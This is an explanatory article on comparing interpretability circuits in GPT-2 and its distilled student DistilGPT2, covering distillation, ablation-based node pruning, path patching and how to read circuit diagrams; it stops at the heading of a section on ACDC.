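# Drawing and comparing circuits in a teacher network and its distilled student

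## Teacher, student and circuit: what is being compared

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network, the teacher. The student takes less compute to run and often performs almost as well, but it may compute its answers differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out) have started to compare the two networks' circuits. A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that perform a given task. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) makes this comparison for the language model GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2.

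### Training on soft targets

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, first divide every logit by a number T, the temperature:

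$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose three tokens have logits 6, 3 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at T = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 3. The order stays the same, but the distribution is flatter, or "softer", and the unlikely tokens have probabilities large enough to influence training.

Why care about the unlikely ones? Because they hold much of the information about how the teacher generalises. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A plain label ("BMW") carries none of this. The student therefore trains on the teacher's whole softened distribution, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions,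 averaged over the training texts $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{E}_{x}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_i^{\text{student}}(x)}\right]$$

Both distributions use the same T. The loss is zero only when they agree exactly. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

Engineers usually add a second loss term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as 1/T², so they multiply the soft term by T² to keep the two terms balanced. The temperature also affects which logits the student is trained to match. When T is large and both sets of logits average zero, the gradient on each student logit $z_i$ is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/NT^2$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Training then pulls each student logit towards the corresponding teacher logit. At lower temperatures,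 there is much less pressure to match logits far below the average.

The method worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training without regularisation, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

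So soft targets give the student a lot of information about which outputs go with which inputs, but no direct information about how the teacher computes those outputs. The loss has no term for a layer, a connection or an intermediate result, so a student that gives the same probabilities as its teacher on every training text has a loss of zero, however different the two networks are inside.

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this freedom. Its experiments used composite images with up to three cues to the correct class: a photograph of an object, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a patch of scrambled pixels whose position indicated the class. Removing cues at test time showed which ones a network relied on. When both training sets included the patch, teacher and student both learned to use it and ignored the pictures,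 an instance of simplicity bias. But a student could learn to classify by the clothing even when the teacher's training data had no clothing, provided that clothing and patch went together in the student's own data. The student then learned to predict from the clothing the same labels that the teacher had based on the patch.

That result is limited evidence about language models. The students were image networks with the same architecture as their teachers, and the teacher's and student's data often differed by design. Wu and colleagues also define a mechanism by behaviour, as the set of changes to the input that leave the output unchanged, so they did not need to examine the networks' internals, which would require a description of the parts.

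### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 are both transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers standing for the token, and every layer adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

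$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final position's vector into logits.

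Connections in a circuit may skip layers, because layers only add to the stream. What a component in layer 4 adds stays there until a later component cancels it, so a component in layer 9 can use it directly.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position it is updating, and key and value vectors at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key and applies a softmax to the results, which gives a set of weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that these steps form two separable operations. The QK circuit, made of the query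 and key matrices, determines which positions the head draws on. The OV circuit, made of the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes given those positions. (These are "circuits" in a narrow sense, since each lies within one head.) For example, in a prompt that counts upwards, a head's QK circuit might place nearly all the weight on the last numeral. Its OV circuit determines whether it then writes that numeral or the next one up, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show which it writes.

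Elhage and colleagues also showed that the heads in a layer run in parallel and contribute independently, so the layer's attention output is the sum of their contributions. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer. MLPs apply two linear maps, with a non-linear function in between, to each position separately. They can transform information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

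Rai and colleagues describe the model as a graph and a circuit, in the wider sense, as the subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. In early work, the nodes were features, which are human-readable properties such as "animal". Later studies mostly use whole components as nodes, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. Haskins and Adams apply this version to teacher and student. The standard small example has two heads. If the name "Dursley" has appeared once in a text that later breaks off after a second "D", a transformer can continue with "urs". One head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, the induction head, uses that record to find the position and raise the logit of "urs".

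### The two models

The teacher is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 124 million parameters. The student, DistilGPT2, has 6 layers, also with 12 heads each, and 82 million parameters. The teacher therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, compared with 72 heads and 6 MLPs in the student. The student has half the layers but about two thirds of the parameters because it keeps the embeddings at full size. Haskins and Adams chose a small pair because extracting and comparing full circuits gets much harder as models grow.

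Hugging Face's documentation page *DistilGPT2* says the model was trained on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the corpus behind GPT-2. The teacher and student therefore learned from much the same kind of text, and the data mismatch that drove Wu and colleagues' clearest case is mostly absent. The two models still differ in depth, so a computation that passes through heads in seven different layers of the teacher cannot have a step-for-step copy in a student with six. However, the student probably started with some of the teacher's weights. Hugging Face describes a procedure similar to the one Victor Sanh and colleagues used in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), where the student is initialized with every second layer of the teacher.

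The student is somewhat worse than the teacher as a general language model. After fine-tuning on WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 21.1 against the teacher's 16.3 (lower is better). Average perplexity over Wikipedia articles reveals little about any one ability, and circuit analysis needs a narrow task with an answer that is easy to score.

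### Three tasks

The *numeral sequence completion* task comes from *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023). A prompt begins "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", continues this pattern up to 4, and stops after a fifth "done in". The correct next token is 5. Unlike a bare "1 2 3 4", this prompt requires the model to pick out the members of the sequence from among other words.

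Lan and colleagues pair each prompt with a corrupted version that replaces the numerals with random ones and keeps every other word. For example, 1 2 3 becomes 8 1 4, and the prompt begins "Van done in 8. Hat done in 1." They never make the last two numerals consecutive, because that could still give a model a sequence to continue. The corrupted prompt has numerals in the same places but not in order, so any difference in a component's activity between the two versions must come from the sequence.

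They also kept only prompts on which the model gave the correct answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one. Haskins and Adams took their data from this study, so their prompts had been filtered for GPT-2's success but not the student's. For that reason alone, one should expect some gap in the teacher's favour.

In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on the task.

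The *greater-than* task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is correct, so its score has to sum probabilities over a range of tokens, whereas the numeral and IOI tasks each compare one correct token with one incorrect token.

### Scoring and intervening

For the one-answer tasks the usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the numeral task the wrong token is the last numeral in the prompt (4, when the answer is 5). In IOI it is the other name. At T = 1 both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels:

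$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{\text{correct}})}{\exp(\ell_{\text{wrong}})} = \exp(\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}})$$

A logit difference of x means the correct token is $e^x$ times as likely as the wrong one. At zero the two are equally likely, and below zero the wrong one is more likely.

On 100 numeral prompts, Haskins and Adams measured an average logit difference of 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2. These correspond to geometric mean probability ratios of about 450 to 1 for the teacher and 43 to 1 for the student, so both models clearly favour the right numeral over the last one. On IOI, the teacher scores 3.26, or about 26 to 1, but the student scores −0.29, which puts the correct name slightly behind the wrong one. A circuit found in DistilGPT2 on IOI prompts is therefore not the circuit of a model that can do the task, which is a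 good reason to make the numerals the main case. On both tasks, the score compares only two tokens, so a model could do well on it while giving some third token a higher probability than either.

Researchers use ablation to test whether the logit difference depends on a particular component. They run the model on a normal prompt but replace the component's activation, here usually with its average over corrupted prompts. The average still reflects the presence of numerals at those positions, but not their order. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model was relying on information about the sequence that the component supplied. If it hardly changes, the component can be considered for removal from the circuit.

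Activation patching, in the form used for these tasks, goes the other way. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, where the score is poor, and copies in one component's activation from the clean run. If the score recovers, that single activation was enough to bring back some of what the corruption destroyed. Ablation is thus a test of whether a component is needed, and patching a test of whether it suffices, and a component can pass one and fail the other. (Path patching is a finer variant that alters only what one component passes to one other.)

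The question is whether GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, which both continue 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, do so in the same way. A network could find the last numeral and add one. It could add one only after checking that the numerals are rising in order. Or it could have memorized, from lists on the web, that 5 tends to follow 1 2 3 4. Each method would earn a high logit difference on the clean prompt, and the distillation loss would distinguish them only on training text where their outputs differed. Finding out which method the teacher uses, if it is any of these, and whether the student uses it too, requires identifying which of the teacher's 156 heads and MLPs, and which of the student's 78, take part in the task.

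## Choosing the nodes by repeated ablation

The teacher's 156 heads and MLPs have 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, which is too many to test each one and take the smallest that still continues the sequence. Researchers therefore search greedily, deciding whether to keep each component before moving to the next. Haskins and Adams take their search from the study that supplied their numeral prompts. Lan and Barez describe this search, which they call iterative pruning, in an earlier version of that study, *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model* (2023).

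### Backward and forward sweeps

The search begins with the whole model as the candidate circuit. At each step the researcher ablates one component by replacing its output with its mean over corrupted prompts. The researcher then computes a performance score, the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the intact model's. If the score is below a threshold $T_n$, the component goes back into the candidate circuit. Otherwise it stays ablated for the rest of the search.

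Let $M$ be the set of all components and $C$ the current candidate circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $C$ keep their own activations. The rule is then to discard a component $c$ if

$$\frac{F(C \setminus \{c\})}{F(M)} \ge T_n$$

Lan and Barez set $T_n$ at 80%.

The first sweep runs backward, from the last layer to the first, and tests the MLP before the heads in each layer. The second runs forward from the first layer and tests the heads before the MLP. Backward and forward sweeps alternate until a complete sweep removes no nodes.

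It makes sense to start by searching backward, because an early head often matters only through the later components that read its output. Once the search has discarded those components, it can usually discard the early head too. But a single sweep can leave in components that could be removed. Suppose a late head only passes on the output of an early one. The search tests the late head first, while the early head is still working, and may keep it. If the search then discards the early head, the late head has nothing left to pass on, and a second sweep can remove it. Some components also work against the correct answer, so discarding one raises the score and may let the search discard another component that it had to keep before.

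When the search stops, the circuit scores at least 80%, and removing any one remaining component would take it below 80%. Removing two at once might still leave it at 80% or above. For example, one head might add an irrelevant signal to the residual stream and a second head might subtract it. Ablating either head alone lowers the score because it leaves the signal or its negative behind, but ablating both does not, so a search that tests components one at a time will keep both.

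### A shared allowance

With a threshold of 80%, all the removals together may reduce the logit difference by at most 20%. Consider a toy network with three parts whose effects add up, contributing 15%, 10% and 75% of the logit difference. If the search tests the 15% part first, it removes that part, leaving 85%. It then keeps the 10% part, because removing that as well would leave only 75%. If the search tests the 10% part first, it removes that part, leaving 90%, and then has to keep the 15% part. The same network therefore yields a circuit with the 10% and 75% parts or one with the 15% and 75% parts, depending on the order of testing.

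Haskins and Adams word the rule differently. They give the threshold as 0.20 and describe each component they keep as one whose ablation alone lowers the logit difference by at least 20%. In the toy network, that rule would discard both small parts because neither contributes 20 points. The remaining circuit would score 75, below the 80% it was meant to preserve.

The published numbers fit the shared allowance much better. Lan and Barez report that their numeral circuit keeps 81.01% of GPT-2's logit difference, so only about one point of the allowance is left. When they removed each of the circuit's 14 heads in turn from the finished circuit, the drop ranged from 44.29% for T-L0-H1 (head 1 of layer 0 in the teacher) down to 4.09% for T-L8-H9. For nine of the heads, the drop was less than 20%. These nine are in the circuit because the remaining allowance was too small for even a 4% drop.

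Haskins and Adams drew their circuits with code from the same study. When they varied the threshold, the circuit kept a share of the logit difference close to one minus the threshold, as expected if all the removals shared one allowance. So they very likely applied the cumulative rule and described it loosely. The 20% figure for single components may come from a separate definition in Lan and Barez, who call a head "important" if removing it from a circuit causes an average drop of at least 20% across their three tasks (numerals, number words and months). They use that label after pruning to choose which heads to discuss.

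The difference in wording affects how to read a circuit diagram. Every node would have a large effect of its own under the single-component rule. The cumulative rule keeps a node if removing it, in addition to those already removed, would impair the network too much, so the node's own effect may be small.

"Alone" is ambiguous too, since a researcher can remove a head from the intact model or from the pruned circuit. Lan and Barez did both for their most important heads. The drops on the numeral task were:

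| Head | Removed from the intact model | Removed from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| T-L0-H1 | 4.60% | 44.29% |
| T-L1-H5 | 14.30% | 27.83% |
| T-L4-H4 | 13.10% | 33.19% |
| T-L7-H11 | 47.21% | 41.64% |
| T-L9-H1 | 8.78% | 34.94% |

T-L7-H11 is the only head whose ablation lowers performance by more than 20% when the rest of the model is intact. A literal 20% test on the intact model would therefore discard the other four heads, including T-L9-H1, which Haskins and Adams later match with a head in the student. Among the MLPs, those in layers 0, 8, 9, 10 and 11 would pass.

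Lan and Barez offer two explanations for the gap between the columns. GPT-2 may have backup routes for numerals that take over when a main component fails, and pruning has removed those routes from the circuit. Alternatively, the heads in the table may be backups that matter only after other components have been removed. The numbers fit either explanation. Whatever compensates for the loss of T-L0-H1 on numerals does not seem to work for number words ("two three four"), where removing that head from the intact model lowers performance by 91.90%.

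For the teacher, Haskins and Adams report drops of 27.83%, 33.18%, 41.64% and 34.94% for the last four heads in the table. They define the drop relative to the unablated model, but these figures match the right-hand column to within 0.01. The figures are therefore probably drops from the pruned circuit, and they overstate how much the working teacher depends on three of those four heads.

### Which circuit the search finds

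Backups make the order of removal matter more than it does in the toy network. If two heads can do the same job, removing either one from the intact model has little effect. The search therefore discards the one it tests first and keeps the other, which is now needed. The circuit will show only one of the two heads, and the direction of the sweep determines which one.

The first sweep starts at the last layer, so it tests late components when little of the allowance has been used. This favours circuits made of earlier components. The numeral circuit in GPT-2 contains no heads from layers 10 or 11. Those heads may do little for the task, or several of them may each do a little and the search removed them first. Running the search again in a different order would help to distinguish these explanations.

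Lan and Barez found several circuits for the same task, with slight variations and similar performance. The important heads appeared in most of these circuits, whichever method, metric or dataset they used, so they put little weight on the less important heads. Their number-word circuit, for example, also works on numerals. It contains all but one of the heads in their numeral circuit, plus some others, and keeps 87.35% of the logit difference on numerals, compared with 81.01% for the numeral circuit. A different circuit can score higher because pruning stops when no further removal would keep performance above the threshold, and doesn't search for the best-performing circuit. Circuit size also varies. When Haskins and Adams repeated the extraction at several thresholds, they got 18 or 19 heads each time.

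The choice of heads still matters. Lan and Barez also ran the numeral prompts through the circuit for indirect object identification, which has 26 heads and all the MLPs. It scored −6.70%, meaning it slightly favored the wrong numeral.

The teacher's and student's circuits can differ just because the searches took different paths. A minor head may be missing from the student's circuit because the student has no such head, or because the search removed it before the drop in performance reached the allowed limit. The size of a circuit can also depend on the search path. Heads that remain when the ablation is repeated in many different orders are much better evidence. A researcher who thinks the student has lost a function should look for it in the whole student as well as in its circuit.

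### What replaces a discarded component

The search has to replace each ablated activation with some value. Setting it to zero deletes everything the component supplies. In a numeral prompt, that includes the order of the numerals, the presence of a numeral at that position, and any constant amount the component adds on every prompt. Later components then receive inputs unlike any in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Using the component's mean activation over corrupted prompts instead removes only the order of the numerals.

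The replacement value thus helps to define the task. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post, puts this as "The ablation determines the task" and illustrates it with indirect object identification. Zero ablation yields a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over prompts of the same kind preserves the expectation of a name, so the circuit covers only the choice between the two names. The choice of prompts for the mean also matters, because an average over ordinary web text would remove that expectation much as zeros do.

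Corrupted-prompt means suit the numeral task's score, which compares two numerals and so measures only whether the model picks the right one. A circuit found with these means can leave out many of the components GPT-2 uses to predict that a numeral comes next, so it may not fully explain how the model completes the sentence.

Besides corrupting prompts with random numerals, Lan and Barez tried repeating and permuting the numerals, and the most important components stayed the same. When they ran one task's circuit on another task's prompts, they ablated by resampling, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt instead of a mean over many prompts. The model actually produces the resampled activation, whereas a mean may not resemble any activation it produces. However, a resampled activation carries a particular wrong sequence and can push the model towards a particular wrong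 answer. For some mathematical word problems given to Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, they saw no obvious way to corrupt the prompt, so they replaced activations with zeros.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, choose the replacement by optimisation. They set the component to the constant that leaves the ablated model with the lowest expected loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbf{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{c \to a}(x)\big)\right]$$

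Optimal ablation fixes component $c$ at the constant $a$ that minimizes the expected loss of the resulting model, $M_{c \to a}$. Any remaining increase in loss therefore comes from the information that $c$ can no longer pass on. "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" reports smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. If so, some components stay in a mean-ablation circuit only because the mean is a poor substitute for their output.

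*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post about models trained so that most of their weights are zero, found that zero ablation gave smaller circuits at a given loss in nearly every comparison, and usually much smaller ones, although zeros are a cruder substitute and might be expected to give the largest. Those models and tasks differ from GPT-2 continuing a list of numerals, but the result suggests that a replacement shouldn't be chosen by the size of the circuit it gives. The better reason for using corrupted means in the numeral study is that they hold fixed what the researchers want to hold fixed.

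### The cost of a search

Each test takes one run of the patched model on each prompt, so a full sweep of $C$ components on $N$ prompts takes $C \times N$ runs. Haskins and Adams used 100 prompts, so their first sweep takes 15,600 runs for the teacher and 7,800 for the student. Later sweeps take fewer runs because they test only the components that remain. With 30 components left, a sweep takes 3,000 runs. These runs are quick for models as small as GPT-2, and Haskins and Adams report that their experiments took less than an hour on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Lan and Barez had 1,536 prompts for each task, so one full sweep of the teacher would take almost 240,000 runs.

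Lan and Barez made only one backward sweep on Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. They judged that enough to find the most important components, but further sweeps might remove more components.

Lan and Barez also tried ablating all the heads of a layer together and discarding the whole group if the score stayed above the threshold. This shortcut saves many tests when whole layers are irrelevant, but it can discard a helpful head if harmful heads in the same layer cancel its effect. In practice it did not lose the most important heads, though they left it out of their reported results.

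Newer methods avoid testing components one by one. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) attaches a learnable mask to every unit, from whole blocks down to single neurons. One training run adjusts all the masks together, with a separate penalty at each level that favours switching units off. The resulting circuits have fewer nodes than those from earlier methods. With no fixed order of visits, the bias of a backward sweep should disappear, but the outcome could still depend on the penalties and on how training goes. (Other automated methods prune edges instead of nodes.)

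### One threshold for two models

A threshold of 80% allows a larger drop in logit difference in the teacher than in the student. The teacher's logit difference on numerals is 6.11, so its circuit must keep 4.89 and can lose 1.22. The student's is 3.75, so its circuit must keep 3.00 and can lose 0.75. These losses would reduce the odds of the correct numeral over the last one by a factor of about 3.4 in the teacher and about 2.1 in the student.

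A head that contributes one unit of logit difference in each model accounts for 16% of the total in the teacher and 27% in the student. The search could therefore discard the head from the teacher's circuit, if it had removed little else, but would have to keep it in the student's.

A researcher could instead allow both models the same absolute loss. To match the student's allowed loss of 0.75, the teacher's threshold would have to rise to about 88%, and its circuit would probably grow. A percentage threshold is better for finding which parts account for most of each model's own ability, while an absolute allowance is better for comparing how much individual heads contribute in the two models. With a percentage threshold, some of the difference between the circuits will come from the student's lower starting score.

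The percentage rule fails when the starting logit difference is negative, like the student's −0.29 on indirect object identification. If ablating a head lowers it to −0.58, the performance score is 200%, which is above the threshold, so the search discards a head that was helping. If ablating another head raises it to +0.29, the score is −100%, and the search keeps a head that was doing harm. The same reversal would occur for the student on number words, where Haskins and Adams measured −1.64, compared with 3.81 for the teacher. For indirect object identification, they started from the head functions that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 and looked for student heads with similar attention patterns.

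## Splitting heads into query, key and value inputs and drawing the edges

Node pruning leaves a list of heads and MLPs but doesn't show which of them use one another's output, so researchers have to test the connections to draw the circuit as a graph. An arrow into an attention head could mean three different things, because the head uses the residual stream to compute its queries, keys and values.

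### One head, three inputs

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches a head. When the head updates position $i$, its query, keys and values are

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention weights and the head's output are then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

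Here $d$ is the length of the query vector (64 in GPT-2) and $o_i$ is what the head adds to the stream at position $i$.

The stream is itself a sum, $x_j = e_j + \sum_u z_{u,j}$, where $e_j$ is the embedding and $z_{u,j}$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ at that position. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so the query contains one term for each earlier component, and so do the key and the value. A researcher can therefore give the head three copies of the stream and change one component's term in only one of them. (The separation is slightly imperfect, because GPT-2 rescales the stream before each head reads it, so changing one term alters the scale of the others.)

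Take the edge from T-L7-H11 to T-L9-H1. Lan and colleagues found that T-L7-H11 brings information about the numerals to the last position in the prompt, which is the final "in". T-L9-H1 attends from that position mostly to the last numeral, and tends to write the numeral after it. The edge between them could be any of these:

- A query edge. What T-L7-H11 wrote at the final "in" affects where T-L9-H1 attends from there.
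- A key edge. What T-L7-H11 wrote at an earlier position, such as the "4", affects how much attention that position receives.
- A value edge. What T-L7-H11 wrote at the "4" becomes part of what T-L9-H1 copies from there.

T-L9-H1 most likely receives whatever T-L7-H11 writes at the final "in" through its query. To receive it through a key or value, T-L9-H1 would have to attend to the final "in", and most of its attention goes to the last numeral. But T-L7-H11 also writes at earlier positions, so key and value edges between the two heads remain possible. The simplified diagram in Lan and colleagues has one arrow between the heads, which doesn't distinguish query, key and value edges.

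The induction head described earlier is a clearer case. It uses another head's record to find the right position, so the other head feeds its key.

Splitting the inputs still leaves something out, because queries and keys work in pairs. Ignoring the rescaling and the constant terms, the match between two positions is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_u \sum_w (W_Q z_{u,i}) \cdot (W_K z_{w,j})$$

where the sums now include the embeddings. T-L9-H1 has 118 possible sources (the embeddings, 108 heads and 9 MLPs), so this sum has 13,924 terms. Suppose T-L7-H11's term in the query raises attention to the "4" only because T-L4-H4, which detects numerals in sequence, has added a matching term to the key there. Cutting either edge would remove the match. A diagram would show two arrows into T-L9-H1, but not that each depends on the other.

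### Patching a single edge

T-L7-H11 has 150 outgoing edges. They lead to five MLPs, to the three inputs of each of the 48 heads in layers 8 to 11, and to the final output. Ablating the head changes what it sends along all of them, whereas path patching can change just one. To test the query edge into T-L9-H1, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and store T-L7-H11's output.
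2. Run the model on the clean prompt as far as layer 9.
3. Make a separate copy of the residual stream for T-L9-H1's query. In that copy, subtract T-L7-H11's clean output and add the stored one. Leave the stream unchanged for T-L9-H1's key and value and for every other component.
4. Compute T-L9-H1's new output, let the later layers respond to it, and record the logit difference.

This tests only the direct connection. If T-L7-H11 also affects T-L9-H1 through MLP 8, that path stays intact because MLP 8 still receives T-L7-H11's clean output.

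The choice of corrupted prompts also affects which edges the test detects. The corrupted prompts have random numerals in the same positions as the originals, so if T-L7-H11 contributes only "attend to the latest numeral" to the query, its contribution will stay much the same and the edge will seem unimportant. The test detects the edge only if it carries something that depends on the order of the numerals.

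To cut many edges at once, the researcher makes the same replacement at every node. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u \to v} \Big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \Big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, and $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary clean run. With none, it gives the same result as running the model on the corrupted prompt. In between, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the patched run itself, so it already reflects any cuts further upstream.

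### Nodes first, edges second

Lan and colleagues treat each head as a single node during pruning and split it into query, key and value only afterwards. They then use iterative path patching to test the connections between the surviving nodes, and discard those that aren't needed for the task. The edge search has its own threshold, $T_e$, which they also set at 80%. Haskins and Adams follow the same order.

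This order saves a lot of work. The teacher's numeral circuit has 14 heads. Even if node pruning kept all twelve MLPs, these components, the embeddings and the output would have only 718 possible edges among them, about 2% of the edges in the whole model. Sweeping those edges on 100 prompts would take 71,800 runs, compared with more than three million for every edge in the model. For each task, the node and edge searches together took one to two hours on an A100.

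The edge search may have had very little room to remove anything, though. The numeral circuit already scores 81.01% after node pruning. If the edge search compares the logit difference with that of the intact model, as the node search does, removing edges can lower the score by only about one more percentage point in total. Removing harmful edges would create some extra room. Otherwise, the search would have to keep an edge that contributes little more than one point, and its arrow in the diagram would look the same as that of an edge contributing forty.

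Pruning nodes before searching for edges can also miss edges. Lan and colleagues justify this order by noting that a head that is unimportant as a whole "may also be unimportant when decomposed", but this isn't always so. Suppose a head adds ten points to the score through T-L9-H1's query and subtracts ten through MLP 10. Ablating the whole head leaves the score unchanged, so node pruning discards it. An edge search on the full model could have removed the harmful connection and kept the helpful one.

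Backup heads cause a similar loss. Once node pruning has discarded one, the edge search never tests its connections. The number-word circuit scores higher on numerals than the numeral circuit does, and it contains six heads that the other lacks (T-L5-H8, T-L7-H2, T-L7-H6, T-L8-H11, T-L9-H5 and T-L9-H7). So at least some of the six probably help with numerals, but the numeral diagram has no arrows to or from any of them.

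Searching the student's edges directly could show how much this matters. A single sweep on 100 prompts would take about 760,000 runs, many more than node pruning needs but practical for a model this small.

### Counting the edges

A head in layer $l$, counted from zero, can receive input from the embeddings and from the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13l$ sources. Over GPT-2's twelve layers these add up to 870. Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, so the number of edges into heads is 36 × 870 = 31,320. An MLP can also use the heads in its own layer, so it has $13 + 13l$ sources, and the twelve MLPs together have 1,014. The final output has 157 sources. These add up to 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small. The same arithmetic gives 7,588 for DistilGPT2:

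| Edges into | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs | 31,320 | 7,236 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 273 |
| Final output | 157 | 79 |
| Total | 32,491 | 7,588 |

The student has half as many heads and MLPs as the teacher but less than a quarter as many edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The matched heads T-L9-H1 and S-L4-H1 show the same effect on a smaller scale, with 354 possible incoming edges for the teacher's head and 159 for the student's.

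Haskins and Adams say the student's circuit has "significantly fewer components" than the teacher's, but they give no edge totals beside the two diagrams. If each circuit contained 1% of its model's available edges, the teacher's would have about 325 edges and the student's about 76. The student's diagram would look far sparser even though the proportion was the same, so a smaller diagram is weak evidence that distillation compressed the computation.

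Proportions can also mislead. If both models continued the sequence by the same method, using the same four heads and the same ten edges, the student's circuit would still take up more than four times as large a share of its graph. It is best to report both the number of edges in the circuit and the number available in the graph, and to compare particular connections where possible.

### Reading the full diagrams

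Haskins and Adams drew both circuits with code from Lan and colleagues, so the teacher, student and earlier GPT-2 diagrams follow the same conventions. Each diagram is a flow chart with arrows running from earlier components to later ones. A label such as "9, 1" means head 1 of layer 9, and MLPs are labeled by layer number. All paths end at a node called "resid_post", the residual stream just before the unembedding.

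In the detailed diagrams, the query, key and value parts of a head are separate nodes. One head can appear up to three times, so counting boxes does not give the number of heads. If only a head's key appears as a receiver, the search found that earlier components affect where the head attends, but that separate inputs to its query or value were unnecessary.

Lan and colleagues also combine their circuits for numerals, number words and months in one diagram. It doesn't split the heads into query, key and value inputs because the detailed version would be too large. It has 23 heads and all twelve MLPs, coloured by the tasks that use them. White nodes with black edges belong to all three circuits, and the most important shared components are grey with a bold outline.

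An arrow in these diagrams means that a connection survived the search, and several things about the connection are missing:

- *Position.* The arrow from T-L7-H11 to T-L9-H1 doesn't show whether the information passes at the final "in", at one of the numerals, or at both. Researchers can draw a separate node for each token position, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification, but a numeral prompt has 23 tokens, so the graph would be many times larger.
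- *Strength.* An edge that barely survived looks the same as an essential one.
- *Sign.* A sender might raise the correct numeral or suppress a wrong one. It might also do some harm that the search never removed.
- *The inside of an MLP.* In GPT-2 each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, but the diagram shows one box. MLP 9 has a larger effect on numerals than any other component when removed from the intact teacher (a drop of 71.33%), so one of the most important steps is also one that the diagram says least about.

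Some diagrams show the strength of each edge. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) drew the circuit for indirect object identification with each arrow's thickness proportional to its importance. In a comparison of teacher and student, this would help show whether an arrow missing from one model's diagram is strong in the other's or was nearly left out there too.

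### Testing every edge: ACDC

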